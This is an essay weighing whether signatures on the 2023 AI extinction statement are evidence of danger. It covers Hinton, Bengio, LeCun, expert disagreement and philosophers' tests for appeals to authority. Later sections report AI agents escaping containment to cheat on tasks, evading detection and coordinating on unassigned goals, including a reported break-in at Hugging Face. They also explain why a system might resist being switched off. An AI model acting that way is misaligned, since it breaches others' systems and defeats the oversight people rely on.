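Dafoe and Russell win this part of the argument easily. Their argument was weaker when they said that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable", because people can expect something without thinking it must happen. They also cited Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Those are very different outcomes, and the combined figure doesn't show how many respondents had the second in mind. Later surveys have reached far more researchers.

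In a reply that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He called his data unique and said time would tell, but didn't address the complaint that he had asked the wrong question.

Dafoe and Russell named Turing, Good, Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Norbert Wiener to show that experts had recognised the risk. They argued separately that the risk was real, using the usual argument about misaligned systems, which they traced to Wiener in 1960.

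### Ten researchers who each think they are alone

The other purpose that the Center for AI Safety gives for its statement, creating common knowledge, concerns what researchers believe about one another.

Suppose all ten researchers in a department privately worry about extinction. None has ever mentioned it, so each assumes the other nine think it is nonsense. Each would speak up only if she could count on at least three colleagues to back her, because she doesn't want to risk looking like a crank. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence as more evidence that nobody else worries.

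An organiser now emails each of them a one-sentence statement and promises to publish it only if at least four people sign. This makes signing safe, because nobody finds out if fewer than four sign, and every signatory has at least three allies if the list is published. Suppose five sign and the other five never open the email. Once the list is public, all ten can say what they already thought, because each can see that four or five colleagues have committed themselves.

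This works reliably only if the list is public. If the organiser had told each researcher privately that the other nine were worried, none would know that the others had been told. A researcher could still expect her colleagues to laugh at her, because people who think they are surrounded by sceptics have a reason to laugh along. With a public list, everyone can see the names and knows that the others can see them too.

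The ten researchers in this example have changed their beliefs about each other, but they have learned nothing about AI and think extinction exactly as likely as they did before. An outsider who reads the five names can't tell whether the other five are worried or think the idea is silly.

It is harder to show that real AI researchers were in this position. Russell, quoted by Slate Star Codex, reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field must take the issue very seriously. Dan Hendrycks said much the same in 2023. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that researchers misread their colleagues. In this survey, researchers who work on language technology gave their own opinions and predicted how everyone else would answer. They greatly overestimated their community's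 faith in benchmarks and in the power of scaling to solve real-world problems, and underestimated its belief in the importance of linguistic structure. But these mistakes weren't about extinction, and researchers could just as well overestimate how worried their colleagues are.

One anecdote suggests that the statement worked. People at the White House laughed when the question of extinction came up that spring. When it came up there again, "no one laughed", according to *AI #14*, a newsletter from the week of the statement.

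### From worried people to a real danger

Some defenders draw a much stronger conclusion. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that when the statement came out, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, said it showed that the reality of the threats from AI was "common knowledge" and "commonly accepted". A list can make it common knowledge that certain people are worried, but Leahy applied the phrase to the threats themselves, and in everyday speech calling something common knowledge also implies that it is true. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety similarly credited the signatories with "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, though their signatures established only that they thought it was one.

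Moving from "serious people worry" to "the danger is real" requires a further premise, that such people would be much less likely to worry if there were no danger. That may well be true, and the case for deferring to experts depends on it. But if the organisers could have found several hundred qualified signatories whether or not the danger was real, then finding them is no evidence of danger, so it matters how they chose the names. A defender of the premise also has to account for disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Each man is a counterexample to the claim that no serious researcher holds his view, yet at least one of them is badly wrong.

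A blogger at Econlib, an economics site, took the disagreement itself as the reason to worry. He noticed that journalists could compile a long list of very clever people on either side. In economics, he wrote, rival lists like that mean "we simply don't know enough to know who's right", and if the same is true of an existential threat, he was very worried. His premise is easier to accept than the first, because it doesn't require the worried experts to be right, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can yet rule the danger out. Eric Horvitz doubted that anything like the AI of his day could take over the world, but he thought even a small chance justified putting time and effort into precautions. A six-month pause is a much greater sacrifice than a research programme, so the people who asked for one in 2023 needed a better argument than that the danger couldn't be ruled out.

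## The view that eminent scientists' judgment is evidence of danger

People who treat the signatures as evidence of danger need signatories who wouldn't worry without good reason, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are their best examples. Both spent decades building neural networks and long thought human-level AI was far away. Both changed their minds in early 2023 after seeing what the newest systems could do.

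### Hinton leaves Google

In March 2023 CBS News asked Hinton, then a vice president at Google, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable," he replied. "That's all I'll say." Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes the exchange. He resigned at the start of May and then spoke about the danger at much greater length.

His change of mind was mainly about how computers compare with brains. He had long thought computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain, according to MIT Sloan's account of a talk he gave that week. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. He now thought the models were very close to being more intelligent than people and would end up much more intelligent, and he asked how people would survive that.

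He gave one reason in a talk at Cambridge that May, which Bengio has summarised. Even an AI system that only ever uses the same principles as human intelligence will overtake people, because digital hardware calculates exactly and computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. Copies of one model can therefore study different material and pool the results. The size of AI systems also mattered, and TIME estimated in 2023 that they might have 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain, in less than five years.

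This is all evidence about how capable AI will become, and Hinton is as well placed as anyone to judge that. It is weaker evidence that a very capable system would harm people, because that claim depends on the older argument about misaligned goals. ChatGPT suggested that this argument would start to matter much sooner, but didn't show that it was right.

Hinton was troubled by this, and told The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. When people asked why he worked on AI, he used to quote Robert Oppenheimer on going ahead with anything "technically sweet", but he no longer does, according to Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026).

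### Bengio's earlier resistance

In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He described his change of mind in more detail that year, partly to correct the press, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and had understood for years the argument that a misaligned system could be dangerous, but it didn't change his plans. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would get large benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for systems that didn't exist yet. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

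When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, and as far as he could tell, OpenAI had mostly just added computing power and data. He and other researchers had argued that such systems still lacked some ingredients for deliberate reasoning, but he had spent over two years on a method of his own that might supply them. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the pause letter. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

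Bengio was harder on himself in October 2026. He wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". He was trying to persuade employees of these companies to quit, so a story of self-deception and awakening suited his purpose. But he didn't invent it for the occasion, since he had already admitted in 2023 to "somehow looking the other way".

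### Warning against one's life's work

Bengio told TIME that changing his mind about his work was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. Because most people would rather not believe that about themselves, many supporters of this view give his warning and Hinton's more weight than one from someone who never liked AI.

American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand testimony, but when a witness is unavailable they can admit a statement the witness made against their own interests, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

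Some made-up numbers illustrate why the reluctance matters. Suppose a lifelong critic of technology would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% if it weren't. His warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it is weak evidence. Now suppose a researcher who built the technology would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. She is less likely to warn in either case, but her warning is stronger evidence because it is three times as likely if the danger is real.

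The courts' reasoning is about honesty, though, and few people doubt that Hinton and Bengio are honest. It is harder to tell whether they are right, and their reluctance is weaker evidence of that. Someone who badly wants an argument to be wrong will search for flaws in it, as Bengio did. He began *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by writing that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If a motivated expert finds no fatal flaw, that is some evidence that there isn't an obvious one. But a person who has just discovered that he ignored a danger for years may overcorrect and be too quick to believe the worst about it.

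Speaking out did not ruin either man. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and both already had the highest prize in their field. It mainly hurt how they saw their own careers. Yann LeCun faced the same risk and reached the opposite conclusion. The pressure to protect his life's work may explain some of his confidence, or he may have looked at the arguments and found them bad.

### Their standing since 2023

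Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, and *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) described him as the front man of alarm. The prize made him much harder for journalists and politicians to ignore. But he won it for his work on neural networks, which was already known to be important, so it shouldn't make anyone trust his views on extinction much more than before.

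Bengio's new roles are more informative. In November 2023 he took charge of an international scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. According to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025), 30 countries back it. As chair, he has to oversee a text that covers more than his own opinions. The 2026 edition concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Bengio would not have put his name to that conclusion if he wanted to exaggerate the danger at every opportunity.

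In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions about the world but can't act on its own. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reported that LawZero started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months of basic research. By September 2026 it had CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

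The Next Web argued that founding LawZero made Bengio "harder to accuse of performative caution". That's fair, since he has reorganised his working life around the problem. But his warnings also no longer go against his interests in the way they did in 2023, because he now runs an organisation that would have much less reason to exist if the danger were imaginary. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, who had been organising letters about AI since 2015. Hinton has no comparable organisation to fund, but he too is now famous for his warnings, and retracting them would be embarrassing.

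Both men sounded more alarmed in 2026. Hinton briefed US senators in September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that even without a bad actor, an AI system may "derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". He means that a system pursuing a harmless goal could work out that people are in the way. In an AFP interview published the same day, Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, 2026, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*). In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

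Someone who already took Hinton's 2023 warning into account learns little from hearing him repeat it in a new interview. The 2026 statements are worth more as evidence where they respond to something that has happened since. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discussed agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them. Anyone can examine those incidents as evidence, and Bengio adds his judgement of how much they resemble the failures he fears.

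Hinton himself gives some weight to eminent names. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he says the biggest recent change was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now calling AI dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt is another of LawZero's early donors.

### What a warning does to the odds

A standard way to work out how far testimony should shift a belief is to multiply the odds that the danger is real by a likelihood ratio. The odds are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the testimony is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

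Suppose, using assumed numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 49. A laureate then issues a warning that is three times as likely if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. The odds become 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%.

| What the reader has heard | Latest likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 49 | 2% |
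| One warning | 3 | 3 to 49 | about 6% |
| A second warning that merely repeats the first | 1 | 3 to 49 | about 6% |
| A second, independent warning instead | 3 | 9 to 49 | just over 15% |
| Two independent warnings, then a third laureate's denial | ½ | 9 to 98 | about 8% |

The last row assumes that the denial is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the denial halves the odds. This offsets only part of one warning, since cancelling a whole warning would take a ratio of one third. A ratio of one half is reasonable if researchers find it more comfortable to deny that their work is dangerous than to admit it, but a reader who thinks LeCun is the better judge could choose a much smaller ratio.

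Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are only partly independent, which greatly affects how much the second should add to the first. The two men have known each other's work for decades and were reacting to the same few AI models. Bengio cites Hinton's Cambridge talk as part of his reasoning, and in the acknowledgements of his 2023 essay he thanks his former student David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement. But Bengio signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton had resigned or given that talk, so he wasn't just following Hinton. If Bengio's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the reader's probability is about 8% before hearing from any third laureate.

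Long lists of names make the same problem much worse. Suppose a reader gave each of the 350 people who first signed the extinction statement a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and treated them all as independent. A starting probability of 2% would become odds of trillions to one that the danger is real. No list of names should make anyone that sure. The signatories had read the same arguments, and many had persuaded each other, so the three-hundredth name adds almost nothing to the first few.

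The result also depends on the starting probability. A reader who starts at 20% and accepts two independent warnings rises to 69%. One who starts at 0.01% rises to less than 0.1% and will still think the subject is silly, though the two could agree completely about how trustworthy Hinton and Bengio are. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios either, so readers can't use the calculation to decide what to believe about AI. It is more useful for catching mistakes, such as counting one warning twice or ignoring a denial.

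### Hinton's 10 to 20%

In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades (Protothema, *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI*, 2024). In April 2025, he gave CBS the same range for AI systems taking control away from people (Nolan, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, 2025). The two estimates are for different events, since AI systems could take control without causing extinction.

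He called the figure a "wild guess" on CBS, and said that all experts could agree only that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. He told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "just giving you their gut feeling".

His statements in the autumn of 2026 bear this out. In September he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. He added that nobody knows how to calculate it and that it would be silly to say 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He also thought the disaster might come within ten years, though he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away. Six weeks later El País quoted him in the headline of an interview as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Perhaps he had changed his mind or meant a narrower outcome. But he describes his estimate as a gut feeling,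 so a tenfold difference is unsurprising, and the number is too unreliable to base a calculation on.

Even a well-founded 10% would be wrong to use as a likelihood ratio in the odds calculation, because it is the probability Hinton reached by combining his prior with everything he has seen. A reader who has seen much of the same evidence would count that evidence twice by adding Hinton's estimate to it.

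### Why "take this seriously" asks less of an expert

In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. Constantin (2026) reported the exchange in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

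The passenger would refuse to board even at 1%, so she doesn't need an accurate number. Similarly, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can justify closing the bridge for an inspection without knowing whether the chance of collapse is 2% or 20%. She only has to know enough about bridges to tell that the crack isn't harmless. If Hinton and Bengio are claiming that nobody can safely dismiss the danger, they need to understand AI well enough to see that the reassuring arguments fail. To give an actual probability, they would have to foresee how companies, governments and future machines will behave over decades, and work on neural networks doesn't qualify anyone to do that.

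Bengio makes a related point with a story about two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Fermi was following the scientist's rule of not claiming more than the evidence supports, while Szilard was thinking about what to do. The chain reaction turned out to be possible, which helps Bengio's case, but plenty of other alarming 10% possibilities have come to nothing, and people are less likely to tell stories about them.

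Bengio goes further than asking people to take the danger seriously. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". That standard is harder to accept because people would give up a lot to avoid the risk. Hinton himself expects AI to improve health care, drug development and education. How much people should give up depends on how likely extinction is, and the experts can only guess at that.

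## The view that this is an appeal to authority

A critic can accept that Hinton and Bengio are brilliant, honest and very frightened, and still think their signatures give nobody else a reason to fear extinction. The two men won their prizes for making neural networks work, whereas the 2023 statement is about what machines, companies and governments might do. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong. Other famous signatories made their names in unrelated subjects, and people have collected long lists of scientists in support of claims that turned out to be false. The critic says that if there is a good argument for extinction risk, its supporters should present it without the names.

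Even if the critic is right on every point, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives an example from the philosopher John Pollock that shows why. You think an object is red because it looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. You have lost your reason for thinking it is red, but it may still be red. Likewise, someone who accepts the complaint about authority should go back to what they would think about AI if they had never seen the list.

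### Walton's six questions

Logic textbooks used to treat any appeal to expert opinion as a fallacy. Walton thought such appeals were usually reasonable but provisional. You can accept what an expert says until somebody asks a question that the argument's defender can't answer, and every good answer makes the argument stronger. He proposed six such questions. He thought people question experts too little because authorities have a "halo effect", which makes anyone who challenges them look presumptuous.

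| Question | Answer for the 2023 extinction statement |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Very credible for Hinton, Bengio and Russell, much less so for Grimes |
| Is the claim in the expert's own field? | Partly, since AI researchers can judge what AI systems can do but not how governments will react |
| What exactly did the expert say? | That reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, with no probability or date |
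| Is the expert personally reliable? | Few people doubt the professors' honesty, but other signatories run AI companies |
| Do other experts agree? | Hundreds signed, but LeCun and others disagree |
| Does the expert have evidence? | The statement gives none, though many signatories give some elsewhere |

The hardest question is whether the signatories have relevant expertise, because no one has formal qualifications in human extinction. Even "computer scientist" is a loose description. The Center for AI Safety counted the cryptographer Martin Hellman among its Turing Award winners when it announced the statement, but its list of signatories puts him under "Other Notable Figures". The list is more accurate, since a Turing Award for cryptography has little relevance to AI takeover.

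On its own, the statement fails the question about evidence. Supporters reply that it doesn't have to stand alone, because the signatories also publish arguments. Russell wrote a book about misaligned AI, and Bengio has answered objections at length. Some also change their minds in public. In January 2026, Bengio told Sharon Goldman (2026) of *Fortune* that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". That is a good sign, since someone only repeating a slogan wouldn't report good news. But the research was his own, so he had a reason to think well of it.

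This reply is good, but it makes the signatures less important. Anyone who can follow Bengio's arguments should judge them on their merits. The names matter mostly to people who can't follow the arguments, or who have to decide which of many alarming essays to read.

Some philosophers would reject any appeal to expert opinion. Walton discusses Moti Mizrahi, who argues that an expert's say-so is weak support for any claim and cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi considers only the simplest version of the argument, without the premises that critical questions add. If Mizrahi is right, Hinton's alarm and LeCun's reassurance are both weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction.

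### Believers who only echo one another

Walton's questions work best on one expert at a time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she can't judge the subject herself. He suggested five things she could look at:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
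- what third parties think of their expertise, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Hinton and Bengio have nearly the same credentials as LeCun, but experts' interests can also matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People on both sides of the AI dispute have commercial interests too. Several signatories run AI companies, and LeCun founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to the language models those companies sell.

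The 22-word statement contains no arguments, so a layperson has to look at what the experts say elsewhere. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate even without being able to check the technical claims. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything and the other keeps failing to answer, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be well coached.

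The statement looks strongest in the number of experts who agree with it, with over 350 signatories on the first day. Goldman's best-known point is that such numbers sometimes add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from the followers' opinions, even if there are a million of them.

He proves this with some probability. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, and you then learn that a second expert, Y, believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

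*P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)*

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong. But if she agrees 80% of the time when he is right and only 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds. Her agreement raises the odds only if she has some chance of catching his mistakes, either because she reached the belief by her own route or because she looked for holes in his reasoning.

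Bengio's former students differ on how much attention extinction risk deserves. David Krueger initiated the extinction statement, while Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, told VentureBeat in 2023 that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". By Goldman's formula, some dissent isn't enough to make their agreement informative, because a follower who agrees 80% of the time regardless of the truth also dissents sometimes. Readers would need to know whether the signatories would have been less likely to sign if the argument were bad. That is probably true of researchers who spent years looking for flaws in it, but much less likely for an employee who signed because Hinton had. The statement gives no reasons, so readers can't tell from it which signatories had examined the argument and which had followed someone else.

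David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail when people are good at choosing whom to follow, because a large following is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. This adds little support to the statement, because young researchers followed Hinton for his work on neural networks, long before he made any forecast about extinction.

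### Hinton and the radiologists

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Most people can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether there is one. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople have a reason to trust her next one.

In 2016, Hinton made a prediction that anyone can now check. He said at a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

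Those ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, says there is a "huge shortage". In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been up for more than 60 days. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) also sets a figure of 600 missing workers in the San Francisco area beside the prediction, but that figure is for the technologists who operate the scanners. An ageing population and wider health insurance explain some of the demand for radiologists, so these numbers don't measure the effect of AI alone. But if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse.

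In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis, which is where he was closest to being right. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Kay Wu, 2026) describes how AI systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and how some write preliminary interpretations. Wu adds that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Hinton's clarification also doesn't justify his 2016 advice, which was about whether to train people for a profession.

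Hinton was wrong mainly about matters other than reading the scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, so when software saves them time on one task they spend it on the others. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour. Someone can understand how neural networks learn without knowing any of this, which is what critics mean when they say that Hinton is an expert in the wrong thing. Bolt (2026) used the mistake to argue against AI doomerism in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published in September 2026 on Townhall, a conservative opinion site.

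Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiology should make people distrust his dates and his confidence, but it doesn't show that he always exaggerates. He expected AI to take over radiology too soon, but by his own account he had put AI smarter than people much too far in the future. The reasons he was wrong about radiology apply only partly to extinction. Billing rules and legal liability can stop a hospital from replacing its doctors, but they wouldn't stop a misaligned system that had learned to get around people's rules. They could still delay when people give AI systems enough power to be dangerous, and Hinton's record suggests he may underestimate such delays.

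Supporters of the letters also reply that nobody has a track record on unprecedented events. This is true, and extinction warnings are especially hard to judge by Goldman's eclipse test, because nobody would be left to check one that came true. Eminent sceptics get things wrong too, and Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power as an example. But if nobody can show skill at this kind of forecast, people should trust all such forecasts less, including the signatories'. Cho applies this to himself. He told VentureBeat that he doesn't tell people how risky he thinks AI is, because his authority on the matter is "not well-calibrated".

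### LeCun's case

Anyone who gives weight to Hinton's and Bengio's judgment has to give some to LeCun's. He told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He has made much the same case since 2019.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate others. LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as Business Insider reported, that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even in people. He gave Einstein as an example of a very clever man with no wish to rule.

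Hinton's argument doesn't depend on machines craving power the way a dictator does, and LeCun is probably right that they won't. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It could work this out without any instinct. LeCun answers that engineers can design the goals to prevent this, so the dispute is then about engineering rather than motives.

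He next argues that today's AI won't lead to human-level intelligence. In remarks transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says researchers won't reach it by "just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026). In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* he accuses Silicon Valley of being hypnotised by these models, though he grants that they are superhuman at translation and some coding.

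By October 2026 LeCun was making larger exceptions. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him telling an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is only science fiction and that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the skills an AI system would most need to help design its successor. LeCun could still be right that language models lack an essential understanding of the physical world, but this argument reassured people more in 2023, when he could say that the models were less intelligent than a cat.

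It also doesn't cover other kinds of AI. AMI Labs is trying to build systems that understand the world, plan and reason, and LeCun wants those to be "controllable and safe by design". So his reassurance about the long run depends on engineering. In Seoul he said developing AI is safer than building a jet, given proper standards. He added that AI will improve gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

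LeCun's comparison of AI to jets depends heavily on the claim that AI will improve gradually. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which they could do because no crash threatened humanity as a whole. If AI improves gradually, early failures will be small and engineers can learn from them. But if a system became much more capable than its developers realised, the first serious failure might be one that nobody could correct. LeCun and the signatories disagree on this point, and neither side can settle it by citing a prize.

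The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have helped settle the dispute. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents that year were "totally preventable", and he blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. Better containment would surely have helped, but his description is closer to the other side's worry than he seems to think. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again is also doing what it was asked to do. Bengio worries about systems that pursue a task by means nobody intended, and breaking into another company's computers is a clear example.

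LeCun doesn't claim to have calculated the risk either. He says that any estimate is a wild guess, but that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. How reassuring that is depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. The two-to-one split among the laureates doesn't decide who is right. By Goldman's reasoning, a larger group can deserve less trust than a smaller one if its members are less reliable or depend more on each other.

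### Experts in something else

An early version of Walton's questions asked whether people were citing a source for expertise or for celebrity. Hawking is the obvious example of a source cited for celebrity. Newspapers reported his fear of AI because he was famous, and his fame came from his work on black holes.

Hawking had relevant expertise on part of what he said. The 2014 op-ed claimed that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, which a physicist is well placed to judge. He had no special knowledge of whether engineers could control such a machine. To apply Walton's question about fields properly, readers must ask it of each claim separately.

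Sceptics have appealed to authority too. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker acknowledged that Musk and Hawking took the danger seriously, but replied that most experts in artificial and human intelligence weren't losing sleep over it. This fairly answered an argument from celebrities, because AI researchers know more about AI than Hawking did. But anyone it persuaded should have become more worried in 2023, when several of the best-known AI researchers began to worry. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, led with the result that three out of five experts had said no. Five people are too few to show what a field thinks, and their detailed answers are more useful than the tally.

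Cho also objects to fame inside the field. He has "immense respect" for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, but dislikes what he calls the "hero scientist" narrative, in which a few great people produce the science and explain what it means. He says thousands of people built machine learning over decades, and that the letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top" for a reason. He also thinks that forecasts of catastrophe depend on subjective choices about which outcomes are likely and how bad each would be, so they are "not like the hard sciences". Journalists do encourage hero worship. A headline in The Next Web attributed Bengio's warning to "the most-cited computer scientist alive". Citations measure how often other researchers have used his papers, most of which are about getting neural networks to learn.

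### Long lists that backed false claims

In 1931 three editors in Leipzig published *Hundert Autoren gegen Einstein* ("A Hundred Authors Against Einstein"), a book attacking the theory of relativity. Very few of the contributors were physicists. Einstein supposedly replied that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough. He meant that one sound objection would refute the theory, and that a bad objection was no stronger for having a hundred people behind it.

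The Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998, is a closer parallel. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed its statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating. A bachelor's degree was enough to sign, and only a tiny share of the signatories worked on climate. Frederick Seitz, who wrote the covering letter, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, but his field was solid-state physics. The Academy publicly distanced itself from the petition.

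The petition is a good reason to ignore very large signature counts, such as the one for FLI's superintelligence statement. It is a weaker objection to the 2023 extinction statement, whose leading signatories include people who built the systems they were warning about. A closer climate equivalent to the extinction statement would be a warning that several founders of climate modelling signed and one equally distinguished founder refused to sign.

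Project Steve parodies the practice of collecting scientists' signatures. Opponents of evolution had been circulating a list of scientists who doubted Darwin, so in 2003 the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, started a list of scientists who accept it. Only people named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. Roughly 1% of Americans have such a name, so each Steve stands for about a hundred scientists, and more than 1,400 have signed. Goldman similarly wouldn't advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

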